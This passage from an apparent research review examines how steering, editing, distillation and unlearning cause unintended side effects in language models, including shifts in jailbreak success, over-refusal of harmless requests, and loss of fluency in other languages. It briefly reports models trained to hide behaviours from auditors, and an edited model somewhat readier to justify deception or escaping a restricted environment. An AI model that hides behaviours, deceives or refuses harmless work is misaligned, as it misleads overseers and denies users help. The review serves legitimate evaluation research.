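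Tang and colleagues found their largest side effects in refusals. On Qwen2.5 7B, steering against hallucination cut the share of successful attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 72.3% to 4.4%. MMLU scores stayed between 69.6% and 70.3%. The model still made things up on 77% of the hallucination measure, so steering changed refusals far more than hallucination. This side effect was welcome, and it may partly have reversed damage from the fine-tuning data, which seems to have weakened refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller, mixed effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, successful attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, which could be chance because Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once.

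Other researchers have adopted the same narrow check. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models towards moral concepts, measures general capability on 2,000 MMLU questions and cites the persona vectors paper as a precedent.

### SteerScope's side-effect score

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built a much wider check called SteerScope. They compared 23 methods on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Nineteen change activations, and the other four are full fine-tuning, LoRA and two ways of prompting. Each method is meant to bring a given concept into the model's replies, and they tested most of them on 500 concepts.

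SteerScope has 15 measures. One rates how clearly the concept appears in a reply, from 0 to 2. Three others measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The remaining eleven cover side effects:

- the relevance and fluency of replies, as rated by a judge model
- MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH and IFEval
- TruthfulQA and two measures of social bias
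- harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused

To combine the eleven, the researchers compare each score at steering strength f with the score at strength 0. For a measure j on which higher is better, the damage is

d_j(f) = (x_j(0) − x_j(f)) / s_j,

where x_j is the average score and s_j is the width of the scale, which is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for the rest. The sign is reversed where lower is better. The side-effect score is the plain average:

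D(f) = (1/11) · Σ_j d_j(f).

A D score of 0.10 means that the measures worsened by a tenth of their scales on average. Like the overall MMLU score, this average can hide a concentrated loss. If fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and nothing else changes, D is only 0.018. Gains on one measure also offset losses on another.

Most steering methods have an adjustable strength, so each produces a curve rather than a single result. The horizontal axis shows how clearly the concept appears, and the vertical axis shows D. Raising the strength generally increases both the effect and the damage, which moves a method right and up. One method clearly beats another if it can reach a point further right and lower down.

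### Steering compared with a prompt

By this standard, no activation steering method beat a simple alternative that Yang and colleagues call Prompt Steering. Another language model writes a short instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. Every steering method that had a stronger effect than Prompt Steering also did more damage.

A-PSR, which learns a vector for every layer and adjusts its strength at each token, raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with side-effect scores of 0.11 and 0.12. In a separate comparison on English requests, it had a clearly stronger effect than Prompt Steering on both models. A developer who needs a very strong effect might accept the extra side effects, and a prompt has no setting for increasing its effect.

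The result does not depend much on giving all eleven measures equal weight. When the researchers tried a million random weightings, Prompt Steering was unbeaten in 99.8% of them on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger. When the random weightings favoured a few measures heavily, the figures fell to 89% and 92%. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities is therefore more likely to find a method that beats Prompt Steering.

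Some of the measured damage is also hard to separate from the intended effect. A reply about tax returns that brings in beekeeping is less relevant, even if beekeeping is the concept the developer asked for. The instructions for writing the prompts and the training examples were to include the concept even where it did not fit. This affects prompting as well as steering, so it matters less for comparing them than for measuring the absolute size of the damage.

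Weak steering sometimes improved MMLU on the smaller model. Reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the direction of the change seems to matter as well as its size. Which methods ranked safest also depended on the measure. On the larger model, the ranking by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other rankings. A method that does well on MMLU may therefore still make the model refuse harmless requests.

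### Results in other languages

SteerScope also tests whether a method that learned a concept from English examples works on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives changes in points on the 0-to-2 scales, relative to the unsteered model in the same language. "Other" is the average of the four languages.

| Method | Concept gained, 2B: English → other | Relevance lost, 2B: English → other | Relevance lost, 9B: English → other |
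|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.08 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.20 → 0.27 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 → 1.09 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.39 → 0.59 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.44 → 0.82 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.38 → 0.67 |
| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.41 → 0.71 |

The concept usually carried over to the other languages, but replies lost more relevance than in English. On the smaller model, the loss grew for 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English to compare. The two exceptions, FLAS and a single-layer version of A-PSR, also had a weaker effect outside English, so there was less steering to do harm. On the larger model, the loss grew for 14 of 15 methods. Fluency changed less consistently, with larger losses for 9 of the 13 methods on the smaller model.

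These counts include prompting and fine-tuning, whose losses of relevance mostly grew too, so the problem is not specific to activation steering. It was much worse for some steering methods, though. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to produce the vector from a description of the concept, lost more than twice as much relevance outside English as in English on the smaller model. A developer who tuned it on English requests would badly underestimate how much relevance its responses lose in Korean.

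Of the five abilities that capability suites usually omit, SteerScope covers over-refusal and, in part, other languages. It does not test knowledge or mathematics in languages other than English, or whether a model makes the same decision when a request is repeated. It also does not test calibration, tool use or performance on long inputs. Yang and colleagues could measure calibration without running the model again, because they already score MMLU from the values the model assigns to each option.

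### How steering one behaviour changes 66 others

SteerScope measures the same side effects for every concept. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how steering each of 67 behaviours changes the other 66. The behaviours include asking for clarification, showing empathy, adding examples and refusing borderline requests. The results for each model form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

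For example, to find the entry for how steering initiative affects asking for clarification, the researchers compute a vector for initiative from about 50 pairs of prompts that encourage or suppress it. They then steer the model at five strengths, from negative to positive, while it responds to 96 prompts such as "Book me a flight." At each strength, the model writes four replies to each prompt, and a judge model rates how much each reply asks for clarification. Most ratings run from 1 to 4.

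For each prompt p, they fit a straight line through the 20 ratings. Its slope β_ijp is the change in behaviour j per unit of steering towards behaviour i. The matrix entry is the average slope,

M_ij = (1/96) · Σ_p β_ijp.

The total change in average rating is Δ_ij = w_i · M_ij, where M_ij is the change per unit of steering strength and w_i is the distance from the lowest strength to the highest. If the strengths run from −2 to 2 and the average rating rises by 0.1 per unit, the total change is 0.4 points. The researchers chose each range so that the model's text stayed coherent.

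Two behaviours count as coupled if the 96 slopes differ consistently enough from zero, after a correction for testing thousands of entries. Only behaviours that responded to their own vector count as sources, which leaves 52 each for Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, and 47 for Qwen2.5 7B. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs were coupled, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median coupling was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards clearer explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points.

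About 64% of the variance in each matrix follows one pattern, in which many vectors make replies either more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and background, or shorter and blunter. Length explains at most 19% of the couplings, so a judge that rewards longer replies can't fully account for the pattern. The pattern was also much weaker in unsteered replies, where it explained no more than 10% of the variance in ratings. About half of the individual couplings depended mostly on something else, as did most of the effect on the core safety behaviours in the two Gemma models, so a developer can't rely on watching for wordiness alone.

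Most of these behaviours concern how a reply reads rather than whether it is correct. For example, the judge can rate how persistently a model looks for a bug, but nobody runs the repaired program. Another behaviour is admitting uncertainty, but a model can admit uncertainty more often without becoming better calibrated. The matrix therefore complements a capability suite but can't replace one.

### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

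A common shortcut is to compare two steering vectors and assume that similar vectors have similar effects. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors of length 1, it is

cos(v_i, v_j) = v_i · v_j = v_j · v_i.

The cosine is symmetric, so it predicts the same effect of i on j as of j on i, but the actual effects can differ. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behaviour affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A stricter test confirmed nearly all of these pairs on the Gemma models and 46 of 53 on Qwen.

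Any similarity score must get one direction wrong in every such pair, but it could get all the other directions right. Its best possible accuracy on signs is therefore 87% to 91%, so asymmetry explains only a small part of why cosine does badly. In tests on behaviours left out of the fitting, cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in effects, and the best variant only 23%. Vectors closer to the refusal vector also did not raise refusals more, so a low cosine with that vector is not evidence that steering will leave refusals unchanged.

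### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues' own method treats the behaviour to steer and the behaviour to predict differently. It uses 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary, unsteered replies per model, compared with about 128,000 steered replies for a full matrix. From these, the researchers learn two things. A probe r_j predicts the judge's rating for behaviour j from the activations at a later layer. A linear map W predicts the activations at that layer from those at the earlier layer where steering takes place. The forecast is

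M̂_ij = (W·v_i) · r_j.

W estimates what the steering vector becomes by the later layer, and the probe estimates how that changes the rating. Swapping i and j gives (W·v_j) · r_i, which can have a different sign.

The table compares this forecast with cosine and a reference method that ranks behaviours by how strongly they responded to other vectors. The signs cover only the tenth of effects that each method predicts to be largest. The last two rows give the share of each method's top five picks that were actually among the largest tenth.

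| Measure | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign right, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Sign right, cosine | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Rank correlation with real effects, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Rank correlation with real effects, cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Top five picks correct, forecast | 25% | 34% | 26% |
| Top five picks correct, average past response | 54% | 44% | 42% |

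The forecast gets 68% to 78% of signs right, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. This is a useful improvement, but the forecast beats cosine by only two to four points, which could be chance. It is more clearly ahead at ranking effects across all the behaviours. It can also be used for behaviours without a working steering vector, which cosine can't handle.

The forecast is a poor way to find the largest side effects. A list of the behaviours that respond strongly to almost any steering is more useful for deciding what to test first, but making that list requires running at least part of the matrix with other vectors. The forecast flagged only about a fifth of the truly large effects, though it got the sign right for at least 90% of those it flagged. A developer could use it to choose additional tests, but not to declare a vector safe.

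### Side effects among safety behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked more closely at safety. They used five steering methods to remove refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce bias in three models, and measured changes on 18 data sets. If y_d is the original score on data set d and y′_d is the score after steering, their measure of side effects is

E = √( (1/n) · Σ_d (y′_d − y_d)² ),

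where the sum covers the n data sets outside the target area. Squaring stops gains on one data set from cancelling losses on another, which SteerScope's average allows. But E counts a welcome change as a side effect too, so a high value does not always mean harm.

Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, were among the most affected, with losses of up to 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political opinions by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Average changes in reasoning stayed below 2%. The reasoning tests used multiple-choice science and expert questions, as a typical capability check does, so such a check would have found almost no change.

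In their standard setup, Siu and colleagues rejected any steering setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary requests. Without this filter, steering against refusals and hallucination worked better, but side effects often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target kind of request usually reduced side effects, but it worked less well for bias because those prompts looked too much like ordinary ones.

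Siu and colleagues also found little change on LongBench v2, a test with long inputs. This does not contradict the loss of retrieval that Luo and colleagues measured, because scores on LongBench v2 had little room to fall. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25% on average, and Llama 3.1 8B scored only about 30% without steering in the LongSafety experiments.

An aggregate score can also hide a failure to change the behaviour a developer is targeting. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares the effects of steering meant to reduce social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, and aggregate scores concealed this difference. Most people use fine-tuned models, so tests on pretrained ones could overstate how well steering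 works in practice.

### Model judges and small models

All three wide suites use language models to rate replies. SteerScope uses GPT-4o-mini to rate concepts, relevance and fluency. In an earlier study of the same ratings, the judge agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57), but neither agreement was very close. Averaging thousands of ratings removes much of the random disagreement, but not a bias that affects every rating.

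The cross-effect matrix depends even more on its judge, which supplied all the measured effects and the ratings used to train the probes. A second judge from another model family ranked replies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. But when a person rated 15 important behaviours, their ratings met the researchers' own standard for agreement with the judge on only four, including empathy and detecting harmful intent. The person was one of the researchers and started from ratings drafted by a language model, so this check was not fully independent. The forecasts may therefore predict the judge's ratings better than they predict what users will notice.

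None of these suites tested a model with more than 12 billion parameters, and the results show no clear trend with size. In SteerScope, A-PSR reduced relevance in English less than half as much in the larger model as in the smaller one, but HyperSteer reduced it more in the larger model. With most methods, the researchers steered layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one, so the depth of the intervention could explain some of the difference. In the cross-effect matrices, the share of coupled pairs rose from 33% in Gemma 3 4B to 49% in Gemma 3 12B.

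Compute is not a strong reason to stop at this size. Ong and colleagues estimate that one matrix takes roughly 200 GPU-hours, at least half of them for the judge. Judging a reply takes the same compute whatever the size of the model that wrote it, so a developer that can train a model several times larger should also have enough compute to produce its matrix.

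## An automated search for side effects nobody named in advance

The steering suites covered far more behaviours than most papers test, but researchers still had to list each behaviour in advance. So did the teams that forecast the side effects of steering and the damage from unlearning. Such a list is hard to write, even for people who have read the training data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine learning researchers to predict which behaviour a set of training data would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right in 86%. Ye and colleagues had searched for data with surprising effects, so the effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict. But they also cite a real case in which data meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus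 4.7 less honest, and this was discovered only after the model's release.

Another approach is to compare a model's answers before and after an intervention and look for any consistent difference. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, using one language model to propose differences and another to test them.

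### How the comparison works

The method starts with three sets of English prompts. Persona has statements in 135 categories, such as agreeableness or a wish for power, and the model answers whether it would say each one. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. BOLD has 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish. A program sorts the TruthfulQA questions into 15 groups by meaning and the BOLD openings into 50. With the Persona categories, that makes 200 groups.

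Both versions of the model answer the same prompts, with a limit of 112 tokens per answer. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each version and describes how their content differs. A hypothetical description would be "Model 1 names people and dates, while Model 2 leaves blanks."

A judge model, Qwen3-Next 80B, then reads this description and one new answer from the same group, without being told which version wrote the answer. It rates how well the answer fits Model 1, from 0 to 100. The new answers come from prompts not shown to GPT-5, so a description that fits only the first 20 examples should fail on them.

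The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well these ratings separate the two versions. Suppose the judge rates three answers from the original model at 80, 60 and 40, and three from the changed model at 70, 30 and 20. Pairing each original answer with each changed one gives nine pairs, and the original is rated higher in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie counts as half. Ratings no better than chance give an AUC of about 0.5, and ratings that separate the versions perfectly give 1.

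Luck moves the AUC too. With N ratings, half for each version, its standard error around 0.5 is about

1/√(3N),

which is 0.05 for 120 ratings and 0.03 for 400. Testing 135 useless descriptions at the usual 5% level would also let about seven through. Pope and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

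p_i ≤ 0.05 · i/M,

and accepts the first i descriptions. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted descriptions should then be false alarms. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) aims at the same error rate for guesses by an AI auditor.

Finally, GPT-5 summarizes the accepted descriptions as a list of themes, which the researchers did not test separately. Proposing and testing each description costs about nine cents, so all 200 cost around $18, plus the computing needed to produce the answers.

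### Thirty-six planted personas

Pope and colleagues checked the method by planting known differences. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer like a certain kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone who wants power, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They did this four times for each of 36 personas, using prompts about the other 35. In response to a statement about same-sex attraction, the ordinary model's answer cited current science, while the Hindu persona's answer referred to the Vedas and dharma. GPT-5's description identified the Hindu outlook.

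The method recovered all 36 personas in every run, but by a lenient standard: a run succeeded if a judge matched even one of up to 35 descriptions to the persona. A judge with a 5% false-positive rate would produce a success in 83% of runs even if no description truly matched. The average share of prompt groups that revealed the persona, 65%, is better evidence. That share ranged from 88% for wanting to influence the world to 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights, which the model seemed reluctant to act out. Because 10% is only three or four descriptions out of 35, judging errors could account for much of it.

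An instruction to play a character also changes answers more visibly than most training does. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on 1,000 prompts from real chats, using a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume the user is a woman. Neither of their two methods detected this assumption, because it never showed in the answers. Both did find unintended effects of the training, including shorter answers and text that repeated itself or broke off.

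Trained behaviours are even harder to find when a model learns to hide them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI investigator identified such behaviours in 35.5% of attempts through ordinary chat and 58% with the best extra tool. So the comparison's perfect score on planted personas is a poor guide to how many real side effects it would find.

### Distillation, editing and unlearning

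Pope and colleagues then compared three real interventions with their starting models. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

| Intervention | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 | Average AUC of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | 0.63 to 0.71 |
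| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 0.58 to 0.59 |

The judge rated 120 answers per description for distillation, 200 for editing and 400 for unlearning. The test was therefore most sensitive for unlearning but still found the fewest differences there, so unlearning probably changed the model least.

In reasoning distillation, Llama 3.1 8B learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. As expected, it became more analytical and stayed on topic. Less predictably, it more often described itself as an AI without goals of its own, favoured human supervision and rejected harm. It also occasionally introduced Chinese political themes, such as the "Chinese Dream". Pope and colleagues suggest that the model picked up its caution from DeepSeek-R1, which had extensive training on human feedback. But the starting model seems to have had no chat training. It wandered off topic and spoke as a human with a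 life story, and training on almost any assistant's answers might have changed both habits.

A yes-or-no test would have missed some of these changes. The model's agreement with narcissistic statements rose by only four percentage points, yet the description for that category had an AUC of 0.90, because the new model analysed the statements instead of endorsing or rejecting them. Some of the measured difference may be an artefact. The researchers removed the written reasoning before comparing answers, but one description mentions the marker that ends the reasoning, so leftover text may have revealed which model wrote an answer.

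Knowledge editing changes single facts by altering a model's weights directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the method used here, ROME. In its example, an edit made the model describe the physicist Pierre Curie as a doctor without changing its account of another physicist. Pope and colleagues made ten edits to Llama 3 8B, one of which changed a man's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania. On all three prompt sets, the edited model's responses drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. The model presented film and television actors as exiles, political prisoners and victims of assassination. It also turned ordinary questions into questionnaires with rating scales, perhaps because the edits were worded as test questions.

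The most worrying theme is that the edited model was readier to justify harm and deception, but the evidence for it is thin. The description about deceiving people for a good cause had an AUC of 0.58 in its own category and 0.52 in other categories. The description about escaping from a restricted environment had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.49, so it didn't carry over to other categories. Agreement with the Persona statements moved by only 1.5 points on average.

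The edited model also repeated and contradicted itself more, which is a loss of ability. This may come from the software rather than from editing itself. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that the original ROME code can make a model collapse after repeated edits and that a corrected version avoids this. Pope and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

The unlearning model came from *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), which trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B to continue passages from the Harry Potter books as a model never trained on them would. Eldan and Russinovich ran seven benchmarks, all with fixed answer options, and called performance "almost unaffected", with the largest loss being 2.3 points on ARC-Challenge. When Pope and colleagues asked the model to finish sentences about real people and institutions, it more often left blanks or asked the user to supply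 the missing words. It also gave people the wrong jobs or titles and sometimes strayed into celebrity gossip. None of the BOLD descriptions mentions Harry Potter. Benchmarks with fixed answer options could easily miss a model's failure to answer, much as multiple-choice tests missed RepBend's damage to written answers.

### Weak points in the evidence

The unlearning result depends heavily on the judge. When each of two other models replaced Qwen as the judge, the number of accepted differences for unlearning fell from 10 to 1 and 2. For editing, it fell from 88 to 42 and 50. For distillation, it hardly changed with one judge and fell by about 15% with the other. The blanks may be real, since a weaker judge can miss a difference, but someone should count them directly before relying on the finding.

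Pope and colleagues also never compared a model with itself, which would have been the simplest check for false alarms. The closest they came was the unlearning model on Persona, where no description passed in any of the three runs.

An accepted description usually contains several claims, and the test doesn't show which of them the judge relied on. The judge also has no answer key. It can recognise that one model sounds vaguer or more clinical, but a model's manner can change without any loss of knowledge. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) automatically searches for places where one model performs better than another, which is closer to what a capability check needs.

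Moderate losses are also hard to see in this way. If a fault appears in a share p₀ of the original's answers and p₁ of the changed model's, even a judge that spots it every time gives an AUC of only

0.5 + (p₁ − p₀)/2.

The IFEval losses of around 10 points in the automated search would therefore produce an AUC of about 0.55, below the roughly 0.57 of the weakest differences that passed in these case studies. A paired test on a few hundred scored questions is much better at detecting a loss of that size, but someone has to think of asking those questions first.

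### Reaching the omitted abilities

All three prompt sets consist of short, single-turn questions or sentence openings in English. A model could lose the ability to book a flight or find a clause in a contract, and its answers to these prompts might not show it. New prompts would help test some of the omitted abilities more than others.

Detecting over-refusal would require the smallest change to the search. Researchers could add groups of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, along with the harmful ones themselves. The comparison should then pick up a clear rise in refusals or a new habit of lecturing the user. People would have to label the requests as harmful or harmless, but they wouldn't need an answer key. Checking whether refusals are consistent would take more work, because the judge would have to see perhaps ten answers to the same request at once.

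For other languages, translated prompts grouped by language could reveal that a model has started to reply in English or gives shorter answers in Latvian. Testing whether the Latvian is good requires a scored benchmark such as MultiBLiMP. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that model judges do badly in languages with few resources, and that neither size nor multilingual training made them more consistent. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) reviews 33 papers and finds that researchers tend to trust such judges too much.

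Testing tool use requires tasks instead of questions, and the judge would have to read the full record of calls and results. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) shows that this is feasible. It takes 103 tasks that a model failed before training and passed afterwards, and uses another model to find where each pair of attempts diverged. A search for side effects would instead use tasks that the model passed before training and failed afterwards. *Insights Generator* (2026) adds statistical tests of such explanations across many records. But a scored benchmark has to find the loss before a comparison can explain it, because a program still has to check whether each task succeeded, for example whether the appointment moved to Thursday.

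The method is poorly suited to long inputs. The judge reads the prompt along with the answer, so 400 ratings at 128,000 tokens each would take about 51 million tokens. At the prices Pope and colleagues paid, that is about $5 per description instead of nine cents. The judge would also have to find the clause on page 40 itself, which is the ability being tested. Giving it the correct clause would solve both problems, but it would turn the method into a scored test like RULER.

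Testing calibration requires a scored benchmark from the start, because a comparison might show that a model uses "definitely" more often but not whether it is also right more often.
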